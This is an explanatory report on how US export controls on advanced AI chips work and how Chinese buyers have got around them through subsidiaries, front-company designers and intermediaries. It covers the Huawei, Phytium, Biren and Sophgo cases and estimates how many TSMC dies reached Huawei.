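# How restricted Chinese buyers obtain advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries, front-company designers and contract foundries

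## How advanced chips are made and which buyers are restricted

The United States limits the sale of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to Chinese companies, even when the chips are made in Taiwan or South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad rule on these chips in October 2022 and has revised it several times since. BIS says it wants to keep China from using the chips to modernise its armed forces and expand surveillance.

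Most of these controls require sellers to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rather than banning sales outright. For several years, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to ship advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, a processor from the American company Nvidia, and for comparable or weaker chips.

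Some chips have still reached restricted users without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that its controls had "not entirely prevented" diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user or place other than the one declared. The public record describes three ways around the limits. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys finished chips, a front company orders chips from a factory in its own name, or a nominally independent firm in a third country buys for a restricted user. How well each works depends a good deal on what the seller can find out about its customer, which changes as a chip moves from design to use.

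### From designer to data center

Most AI processor designers own no factory. They draw up the circuit and pay a contract foundry to make it. The best-known foundries are Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung. The foundry builds many copies of the circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A packager, which may be the foundry itself or an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. It mounts one or more dies in a package, usually beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A server maker installs the finished chips in computers and sells those to a data center operator, who may use them or rent them out.

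The foundry knows who placed the order, how many wafers the customer wants, and which "node", or generation of manufacturing process, it will use to make them. But it may know little about what the chip can do. According to BIS, contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and an engineer who does examine the file may still struggle to work out the chip's performance. The foundry therefore relies on the designer's own description, which a designer planning to divert the chips has an incentive to falsify.

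If the customer sends the dies to a separate packaging company (an OSAT), the foundry does not see the finished product, and the OSAT can combine several modest dies into one powerful chip. BIS describes a customer who orders a die with slightly fewer transistors than the number that should prompt questions, then hires an OSAT to build it into a product above the legal limit (the agency tightened its transistor-count tests in January 2025). The OSAT handles both the dies and the memory, so it is better placed than the foundry to judge what the product is, but it still relies on the client to say where the product will go.

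Companies such as Nvidia publish the performance of their finished chips, so it is rarely in doubt. Server makers have more trouble verifying the buyer. They know the name on the order and the delivery address, and they can ask who owns the customer and what the machines are for, but after delivery they mostly have to trust the answers. In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, the former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas note that exporters generally cannot tell whether a customer passes its chips on. They were writing about a quota scheme that BIS never enforced, but any hardware sale presents the same difficulty.

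At the last stage, a data center operator may keep its servers and sell only computing time over the internet. The operator knows who pays the bill, but that customer may be working for someone else.

BIS publishes lists of "red flags", or warning signs, and a seller who encounters one must investigate. If doubts remain, the seller should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence. Suppliers can also give each other written certificates stating whether US rules apply to a product. BIS offers a model certificate but does not consider a signed one sufficient on its own.

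### The performance limit

Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on its power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out the measure still in use, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The factor of 2 reflects manufacturers' convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers multiplied. A chip can usually process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes the speeds comparable. If the results still differ, the highest is used. If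 a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

The speeds that manufacturers advertise already include the factor of 2, so the TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's A100, a data center processor launched in 2020, has an advertised peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16, or 4,992. At 8 bits the advertised speed doubles to 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS tells exporters to use the ordinary, dense figure.

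A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the US control-list entry for the most powerful AI chips. The A100 exceeds that threshold by 4 percent. The entry also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their "performance density", TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets that test if its die is about 270 square millimetres or smaller. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials also expected it to cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the 2022 rule. A less strict entry, 3A090.b, covers a band of weaker data center chips.

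The calculation is easy for an A100 because Nvidia publishes the inputs, and BIS assumes the highest speed a manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. A custom chip that a little-known designer orders from a foundry may have no brochure. The foundry gets its starting number from the customer, so it can multiply correctly and still get the wrong answer.

### How US rules apply to a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea

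US export law can apply to a wafer made in Taiwan and sold to a company in Singapore, even if the wafer never enters the United States. It does so through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign chip can qualify if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself a direct product of such technology. BIS considers US technology, software and tools necessary for making advanced chips, so the rule's conditions are hard for a leading foundry to avoid.

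A foundry's sale that falls under US law needs a licence only in some cases, depending on what the chip is, where it is going and who will receive it. The advanced computing version of the rule covers chips and computers above the performance limits. It once applied only if the seller knew the goods were bound for particular countries or companies. BIS later widened it to all destinations and kept that scope when it rewrote other parts of the rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

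The rule is much broader for some companies on the Entity List, the US list of named organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. It has no performance threshold, so even an ordinary chip made with the specified US technology can need a licence if the foundry knows that one of these companies is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. The same applies if the foundry knows that the chip will go into something one of these companies makes, buys or orders.

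A foundry's legal position therefore depends heavily on its "knowledge". US export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a foundry cannot protect itself by declining to look. A careful foundry deceived by a customer is in a different position from one that ignored the signs, but outsiders can rarely tell the two apart from a shipment alone.

### Four kinds of control

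The rules combine four tests, and a buyer who passes one may fail another.

| Basis of the control | What the seller has to establish | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Item | How powerful the chip is | Chips in 3A090.a and related entries, and computers containing them |
| Destination | Which country the chip is going to | China, including Hong Kong; the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5); Macau; and further countries that BIS has added |
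| Named entity | Whether a listed organisation is involved | Companies on the Entity List, wherever the sale takes place |
| Ultimate parent | Where the company at the top of the ownership chain has its headquarters | Subsidiaries anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country |

Suppose a German-owned company and a subsidiary of a Beijing company, both in Frankfurt, each order a server full of A100s. If neither is on the Entity List, the seller needs a licence only for the subsidiary's order.

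The ultimate-parent test took effect on 17 November 2023, and BIS confirmed in guidance in May 2026 that it still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The test also covers chips in the weaker 3A090.b tier and the corresponding computers, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Before November 2023, the licence requirement depended mainly on whether the chips were going to China, so an unlisted Chinese company's Frankfurt subsidiary could generally buy them without a licence if they stayed out of China.

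In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates that listed companies own by half or more, then suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the delay to the truce in the US-China trade dispute. The suspension has less effect on the most powerful chips, because a subsidiary with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence for them anyway. It matters more for chips below the performance limits, where the parent's place on the Entity List may be the only reason to require a licence.

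### The three routes

A company headquartered in China can buy chips through a foreign subsidiary without hiding the connection. The subsidiary, in Malaysia for example, buys finished chips or servers in its own name, often for a data center outside China, and may even share its parent's name. The ultimate-parent test applies directly to the sale, so the seller has to trace the subsidiary's ownership up to its ultimate parent. This is easy when the parent is well known and harder when there is a chain of holding companies. The purchase is lawful if the seller has a licence.

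A front-company designer, by contrast, has a foundry make chips as though they were its own product, when the design or the finished dies are really for a restricted company. It may conceal both who the buyer is and how powerful the chip is, and the foundry has no catalogue entry to check either against. Lin and Harithas, writing for CSIS, cite the diversion of TSMC-made chips to Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List, as an example of how shell companies and intermediary designers can do this. The best-known orders came from the Chinese designer Sophgo, which has denied any business relationship with Huawei. Ordering under another company's name does not remove the licence requirement. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, when BIS listed 13 Chinese chip-design entities in October 2023, it said that foundries would need a licence to send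 chips to them or to parties acting on their behalf.

A nominally independent intermediary is a company in a third country, with no declared Chinese parent, that buys finished chips, apparently for itself, and then resells them, ships them onward or runs them for a restricted user. An ownership search may find nothing, since the restricted user's influence can come from a contract, a loan or a promise to take all the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), therefore tells sellers to look for direct or indirect "ownership or control", though control is harder to prove than ownership. Having a large customer in China does not make an intermediary a front, because many real cloud companies depend on a few large customers.

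In its January 2025 rule, BIS reported "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and cited press and other public reports of Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries. This is good evidence that the agency considered the routes real, but there is very little evidence in the rule of their size, because BIS gave no count of cases or chips.

### What is illegal and what is in dispute

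A seller plainly breaks the law if it ships a controlled chip to a restricted buyer knowing that the sale needs a licence and has none. The rules also cover re-export to another country and transfer within the same country, so an intermediary that lawfully buys servers in Malaysia can still break US law by sending them to China. Lying to a foundry about a chip's performance to avoid the licence requirement is unlawful evasion, whether or not the foundry is at fault.

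Other purchases are lawful, even if US officials may dislike them. An unlisted Chinese company can buy chips that fall outside the controls, and any buyer can receive chips covered by a licence.

Lawyers disagree about renting, in which a Chinese company pays a foreign data center for time on controlled chips without owning or importing any. CSIS counted this among the substantial loopholes in the earlier rules, alongside purchases through third parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since responded with a rule that, from 19 November 2026, requires sellers to have a license for chips they know will go to a data center supplying large amounts of computing to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as a way to stop companies from using remote computing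 to get around existing restrictions.

It is less clear whether the earlier rentals were legal. BIS made several assertions about them in the new rule, but Morrison Foerster, writing for companies with a stake in the answer, calls those assertions "contestable". The new rule suggests that the old ones left room for doubt, although agencies also write rules to spell out an interpretation they already hold. The legality of each rental would depend largely on who bought the chips, who owned the buyer, and what the seller knew at the time. Until a court or BIS settles such cases, the computing power that Chinese companies have rented abroad cannot simply be added to the total for smuggled chips.

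## Early rules and early cases, 2019 to 2023

In May 2019 BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, saying they threatened US national security and foreign policy interests. It added another 46 affiliates that August. The listing required sellers to get a licence to send Huawei almost anything subject to US export law. But TSMC kept making chips for Huawei for another year, because chips made in Taiwan often fell outside that law.

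At the time, a foreign-made chip came under US jurisdiction if controlled American content made up more than a set share of it, or if it fell under the older version of the foreign direct product rule. That version covered goods controlled for national security reasons and some military and space items, and it applied according to the destination country, regardless of who the buyer was.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), in force from 15 May 2020, tied the direct product rule to the customer. A foundry abroad needed a licence if it knew a chip was going to Huawei or a listed affiliate, one of those companies had developed the design, and the plant's equipment met the rule's test of US technology. A circuit design that Huawei produced with US software could also come under the rule, even before anyone made a chip from it.

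BIS allowed foundries to finish chips already in production as long as they shipped them before midnight on 14 September 2020. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May and had no plan to ship wafers after the deadline, according to Caixin's *TSMC cuts off computer chip sales to Huawei under US sanctions* (2020). TSMC's direct supply to Huawei therefore ended on 15 September.

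The May rule covered only chips that a foundry made to Huawei's own designs, so Huawei could still buy a chip that another company had designed, even if it came from the same production line. Several commenters pointed this out, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the design condition in August. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applies the licence requirement "no matter from whose design" the foundry works, so long as the foundry knows of Huawei's involvement. BIS also listed 38 more affiliates, many of them cloud computing businesses, because it believed Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the restrictions. It based the listings on this prediction, not on a finding that a particular affiliate had already evaded them.

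Huawei was TSMC's largest customer after Apple, according to Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* (2020), so it had a lot to lose. It could seek a licence, which BIS presumed it would refuse for most purposes, or look for a manufacturer that did not depend on US technology. A third option was to order through another company, since a foundry with no reason to suspect Huawei's involvement would treat the order like any other. Huawei therefore had a motive to order this way, but that does not show that it did.

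Some suppliers asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how they could "possibly delve that deeply" into their customers' supply and design chains. BIS referred them to the legal definition of "knowledge" and to its know-your-customer guidance. Foundries could learn from these what standard they had to meet, but they gained no new way to find out who would use a chip.

### Phytium and Alchip

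A foundry can know whose chip it is making without knowing what the chip is for. Phytium, a designer based in Tianjin, sold processors for servers and other computers, not specialised AI chips. It reached TSMC through a Taiwanese intermediary, and the case shows how little a foundry may learn about a chip's use when it deals with a designer through an intermediary.

A state-owned electronics conglomerate, the Tianjin city government and a national supercomputing center founded Phytium in 2014, according to business records cited in the Washington Post article *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* (Nakashima and Shih, 2021; republished by the University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). A Chinese military university ran the supercomputing center, and the US had put both on the Entity List in 2015. Phytium was not on the list, and the reporters described its trade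 with foreign suppliers as legal.

One of Phytium's users was the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, headed by a major general. Its scientists reported in papers published in 2018 and 2019 that they had run calculations on Phytium chips, which is good evidence of where some of the chips went. Former US officials and Western analysts, many of whom spoke anonymously, said the center's supercomputer simulated hypersonic weapons, missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The scientists did not discuss these weapons in their papers. Phytium did not respond to the reporters' requests for comment.

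Alchip, a Taiwanese company that prepares other firms' chip designs for manufacture, handled the last stage of design for Phytium and dealt with TSMC on its behalf. Alchip's chief financial officer told Nakashima and Shih that Phytium had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use and had said that its clients were civilians. But a 2018 Alchip news release mentioned work with "China's National Supercomputing Center", which by then had been on the Entity List for three years.

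TSMC could see the processor design and the Taiwanese company placing the order, but it could not tell from its production line which computers the chips went into. It told the Taipei Times (2021) that it had procedures for spotting abnormal transactions and was "not aware" of any product it had made that was destined for military use. Ou Si-fu, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told the newspaper that military uses were hard to trace because a buyer can get a chip off the shelf for one purpose and use it for another. Still, Phytium advertised its chips, and the reporters found the ownership records and scientific papers in public sources, so a more thorough check on the company would probably have raised questions.

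The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List on 8 April 2021. BIS gave its reason in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), which stated that they had obtained US-origin items for activities supporting China's military or its weapons programmes. China's foreign ministry called the listings an abuse of American power. Unlike Huawei's entry, Phytium's did not refer to the foreign direct product rule, so it was unclear whether chips made in Taiwan needed a licence.

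Alchip stopped production anyway. It was gathering documents so its US lawyers could determine whether the products were subject to US export law, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Taiwan says its chip firms will adhere to new U.S. rules*. The decision was expensive because Phytium had supplied about 39 percent of Alchip's revenue the year before. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Alchip's shares lost more than a quarter of their value in four trading sessions.

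An unnamed source cited in *US-China tech war* (Feng and Pan, 2021) said that TSMC had stopped taking new Phytium orders but intended to complete earlier ones. TSMC said only that it would follow the law. The US congressman Mike Gallagher later complained that chips from TSMC were still helping Phytium because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not applied the direct product rule (Vote Smart, *Gallagher Statement on Reports of Chinese Hypersonic Missile Test*). Both accounts could be right if TSMC was still filling old orders, but neither includes shipment figures. In October 2022 BIS applied a new version of the rule to Phytium and 27 other listed Chinese organisations.

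### The October 2022 limits and Biren's redesign

Phytium's assurances concerned military use, which outsiders can seldom check. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that this was a general problem, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between commercial and defence research. The agency responded partly by controlling chips according to their computing power. Sellers now needed a licence to send a sufficiently powerful chip to China, whether the customer was a weapons laboratory or an online retailer.

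The first version of the limit, in force from 21 October 2022, applied only to chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed that was the forerunner of TPP and had a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out. The transfer rate measures how quickly a chip can exchange data with other chips, excluding certain kinds of memory, and matters most when a customer links many processors to work on one AI model. A designer could therefore escape the control by keeping either figure below its threshold.

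The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to control chip designs before they were manufactured. A company headquartered in China could need a licence to send the technology for an above-limit chip to a foundry abroad. BIS suggested that foundries confirm that the sender had a licence, since a foundry that used unlicensed technology could itself break US law. It also suggested that they ask for proof of the chip's final use, such as BIS's model certificate. BIS justified these measures by citing "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips being diverted to support military modernisation, though it named no case in that passage.

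All this assumed that a designer and a foundry could tell whether a chip was above the limits. That proved difficult for Biren, a Shanghai company founded in 2019. TSMC made its BR100 and BR104 processors, which Biren claimed outperformed Nvidia's A100. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2022), that TSMC and Biren had reviewed the designs and concluded that the new rule did not cover them. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein also thought that Biren had a chip just below the threshold.

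TSMC then halted production. eeNews Europe's *TSMC stops work on Chinese AI chip amid sanctions confusion* reports that Bloomberg's source now said the foundry had not reached a conclusion after all. Biren had to either obtain a US licence or show that its chips did not reach both limits, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* (2022). TSMC was also reviewing other Chinese customers' designs.

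Biren reduced the BR100's transfer rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second, 4 percent below the limit, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022). Under a test that required both a high transfer rate and a high computing speed, this change alone would exempt the chip. Biren still hoped at the time that TSMC would make the redesigned version.

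The original figure of 640 was above the limit, so people who thought the chip was exempt may have been calculating the transfer rate differently. An unnamed Biren engineer told the Financial Times that there were several ways to calculate it. One company or trade group commenting on the rule asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to explain how to add up the rate across all of a chip's inputs and outputs. BIS also agreed with a commenter that the measure of computing speed was ambiguous, since the rule had not defined an "operation".

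The Chinese internet company Alibaba was considering a similar step. According to a source cited by TechNode, its chip unit, T-Head, was studying how to alter a new AI processor, although the work could take months and cost more than $10 million. T-Head said its main products were for Alibaba's own use and complied with relevant regulations.

Redesigning a chip to fall below a published limit is lawful, even if it defeats the limit's purpose. The reports do not suggest that Biren hid its identity from TSMC or gave the foundry false figures, as a front-company designer might.

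### The October 2023 rules

BIS rewrote the performance test a year later. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) says the agency had recognised that its first thresholds were imperfect. The new test used computing power and performance density, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it from the controls. BIS also replaced the ambiguous speed measure with total processing performance (TPP) and specified how to calculate it.

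The same rule introduced the ultimate-parent test, which extended the licence requirement to purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from 17 November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces the test to a control on end users in the 2023 rule. The bureau issued the guidance after exporters asked whether it was still enforcing the test.

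Alongside this test, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to more countries, which Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) describes as a measure against circumvention. BIS presumed approval of applications for most of the added destinations, but not if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. Ownership could therefore determine both whether a seller needed a licence and how likely it was to get one.

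In its rule, BIS added five new red flags for foundries, some of them meant to help companies recognise products covered by the foreign direct product rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg say the package was also meant to help foundries identify restricted chip designs from countries of concern. BIS confirmed that companies could use its model certificate for every version of the foreign direct product rule.

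A foundry still had to trust much of what its customer said, including how it would package the chips. According to CSET's *BIS 2023 Update Explainer*, the performance limits have applied since October 2022 to the assembled product, up to a whole circuit board. A die with a TPP of 1,500 is below every threshold in 3A090.a by itself, but four of them in one package have a combined TPP of 6,000, above the limit of 4,800. The foundry may have to rely on the customer to say how many dies will go into each package.

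The foundry was in much the same position when it asked who the chips were for. Checking an unlisted designer against the Entity List would turn up nothing, and the designer could sign a certificate saying that no listed company was involved. The later Sophgo orders at TSMC raised this problem. In 2023 BIS asked the public what further compliance guidance it could give to "foundries receiving chip designs", with replies due by 18 December, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

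## The Sophgo orders at TSMC, 2023 to 2024

The Chinese chip designer Sophgo was not yet on the Entity List when it ordered dies from TSMC. In October 2024, news reports revealed that a research firm had found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor, and that the die matched a design Sophgo had ordered. The US added Sophgo to the list three months later. Sophgo denies ever dealing with Huawei, and no public document shows how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei.

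### Sophgo and Bitmain

Micree Zhan founded Sophgo in 2019, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, which cites a report that Zhan indirectly owned more than 20 percent of the company. Zhan is the co-founder and chair of Bitmain, the largest designer of bitcoin mining chips. In 2023 Sophgo used a Bitmain email address to write to the US Federal Communications Commission, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times.

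In 2021 Taiwanese prosecutors raided Bitmain's operations in Taiwan and accused two affiliates of illegally recruiting Taiwanese chip engineers. Four defendants pleaded guilty and paid fines. Data Center Dynamics describes the affiliates as front companies set up to poach staff from TSMC and another Taiwanese chip company, MediaTek. TSMC still kept Bitmain as a customer, and in late 2024 the journalist Tim Culpan reported that TSMC was preparing to make Bitmain's chips at its plant in Arizona.

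TSMC therefore had some reason to look closely at Sophgo, but none of this history pointed to Huawei. An order from Sophgo for a large AI chip would also have seemed plausible. In August 2024 DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, called Sophgo an affiliate of Bitmain, which it described as trying to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips.

### The teardown and the halt to shipments

The exact dates of Sophgo's orders are not public. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, places the purchases in 2024, but some may have been earlier. The Chinese company iFlytek showed a server containing Huawei's Ascend 910B processor in August 2023, and Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of them that year, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). If those early processors contained Sophgo's dies, TSMC must have been making the dies by 2023.

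TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see who made them, bought a Huawei accelerator card called the Atlas 300T A2. It sanded down the card's processor to examine the circuit, according to heise online's *Surprise*. TechInsights did not publish its report, but people familiar with the work disclosed the result.

A TSMC die in a Huawei product could have been obtained legally, because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the September 2020 cut-off. Bloomberg noted that Huawei was still using one of them in a laptop released in late 2023. The stockpile looked much less likely to be the source of the die in Huawei's 910B after two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered matching chips from TSMC.

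TSMC learned of the finding from TechInsights, told the US government in mid-October 2024, and stopped shipping to Sophgo at about the same time. A Taiwanese official told Reuters that TSMC had also alerted the Taiwanese authorities and begun its own investigation. Publicly, TSMC said only that it had raised the matter with the US Commerce Department and had supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect. It also said it had "never launched the 910B chip", although several Chinese companies had by then bought or displayed it.

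Sophgo said on its website that it had complied with all applicable laws and had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. It said it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. Bitmain called any suggestion that it was involved "false and baseless".

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer that could be used for AI, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List and announced the foundry due diligence rule on the same day. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) covered 16 organisations in China and Singapore, and Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to Entity List* names Sophgo among them.

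According to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, BIS justified listing the group by saying that its organisations were helping to develop advanced chips that supported China's weapons and surveillance programmes, and that they posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". A risk of diversion is enough to justify a listing, but it is a weaker claim than a finding that Sophgo delivered dies to Huawei.

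### The undocumented link

There is fairly good evidence that TSMC made dies for Sophgo and that a die of the same design was inside Huawei's processor. But no public contract, invoice or shipping record shows that Sophgo or anyone else passed dies to Huawei. Reuters said it could not determine how the chip got into Huawei's processor.

The layout of a large processor takes years to develop, and two companies would not arrive at the same one independently. Either Sophgo had Huawei's design, or Huawei was using Sophgo's. But the matching layouts cannot show who arranged the orders, whether other companies acted as intermediaries, or what Sophgo's managers knew.

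CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites government officials who say that all the dies are now with Huawei, a claim that goes further than the public documents. It attributes the orders to "Huawei shell companies", and Epoch AI also calls Sophgo a shell company. That label fits poorly with Sophgo's own website, which lists research centers in more than ten cities, though a working business can still order chips for someone else. "Front-company designer" describes what Sophgo allegedly did with these orders, and no court has ruled on whether it did.

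### How many dies Huawei obtained

The first figure, in October 2024, was "hundreds of thousands of chips". Later estimates are much higher. Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the 910B. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number at more than 2.9 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million matching chips and that they had "likely ended up with Huawei".

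The CSIS figure is a minimum, so it does not strictly contradict the others. The estimates may not be fully independent. CSIS thanks Heim for commenting on its draft, and Heim and SemiAnalysis may have drawn on the same information.

A rough check is possible from the value of the orders. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, also from SemiAnalysis, say that Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. The number of working dies is then:

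working dies = (order value ÷ price per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield

The number of dies per wafer is the easiest input to estimate. The 910B's die has an area of 665.61 square millimetres, and a standard wafer, 300 millimetres in diameter, has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives 106 dies, but fewer fit because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. A standard approximation for the loss, π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × die area), gives about 26 dies, which leaves 80. CSIS also estimates roughly 80.

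Yield, the share of dies that work, is much less certain. CSIS reports that about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. TSMC had several more years to improve the process before it made most of Sophgo's dies, so the yield on them was probably higher. Apple's much smaller phone chip had a yield above 90 percent on a similar process, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so 90 percent would be optimistic for the 910B.

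The price is even harder to determine, because TSMC keeps what it charges each customer confidential. The table therefore works backward, showing what a wafer must have cost for $500 million to buy 2.0 million or 2.9 million dies.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafer price implied by 2.0 million dies | Wafer price implied by 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.5% | 33 | $8,300 | $5,700 |
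| 60% | 48 | $12,000 | $8,300 |
| 80% | 64 | $16,000 | $11,000 |
| Every die counted | 80 | $20,000 | $13,800 |

If a wafer cost $10,000, a round number used only for illustration, Sophgo's $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. Huawei would have ended up with 2 million working dies at a 50 percent yield, or 2.9 million at about 73 percent. Neither yield is absurd for a large die on a mature process, so the calculation supports the general scale of both estimates but doesn't show which is more accurate.

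If the orders were worth $500 million, even 900,000 working dies, at the lowest yield in the table, would imply a price of more than $18,000 a wafer, which counts against the first reports. Either "hundreds of thousands" of dies was too low or the orders were worth much less than $500 million.

The total changes in proportion to each input, but yield affects the estimate most because it is the most uncertain. The number of dies per wafer is unlikely to be wrong by more than a few percent, while raising the yield from 41.5 to 80 percent nearly doubles the total. The sources may also be counting different things. Two million is 69 percent of 2.9 million, so a 69 percent yield would explain the whole gap if the officials counted only working dies and SemiAnalysis counted every die on the wafers. That is a guess, and the number of working dies also depends on what qualifies as working. Huawei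 sells versions of the 910B with between 20 and 25 active cores, the repeated blocks that do the calculations, so it can use some dies in which a core has failed.

The $500 million figure also calls for caution. Reuters' sources based TSMC's possible penalty of $1 billion or more on a rule that allows a fine of twice the value of the transactions. That implies transactions of at least $500 million, but the two figures may share an origin, in which case neither independently confirms the other.

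### From dies to processors

The Ascend 910B contains one of these dies and the newer 910C contains two. By CSIS's count, 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million 910Cs, but industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which leaves about 750,000 usable processors. The same calculation for 2.9 million dies gives about 1.09 million.

Patel and colleagues divide the dies differently, saying that 2.9 million were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, or 1.85 million processors before packaging losses. Estimates of how many "chips" Huawei got from TSMC can therefore range from 750,000 to nearly 3 million, depending on whether the writer counts dies or processors, which processor they mean, and whether they subtract losses. A higher processor count does not mean more computing power, since a 910B has half as many dies as a 910C. CSIS reports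 that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a trained model, and compares less favorably when training one.

### The effect on Huawei's output

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them 910Bs. In September 2025 they forecast 805,000 for that year, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated about 800,000 for 2025.

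These figures give an estimate of how many dies Huawei used. In 2025, the 653,000 910Cs needed two dies each and the other 152,000 processors needed one, for a total of 1.46 million. Production in 2024 needed at least 507,000 dies, and at most about 760,000 if nearly half the processors were 910Cs. The total for the two years was therefore 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, or 2.6 to 3.0 million if a quarter of the packages failed. A stock of 2.9 million could have supplied nearly all of Huawei's Ascend production in 2024 and 2025 without any dies from Chinese foundries.

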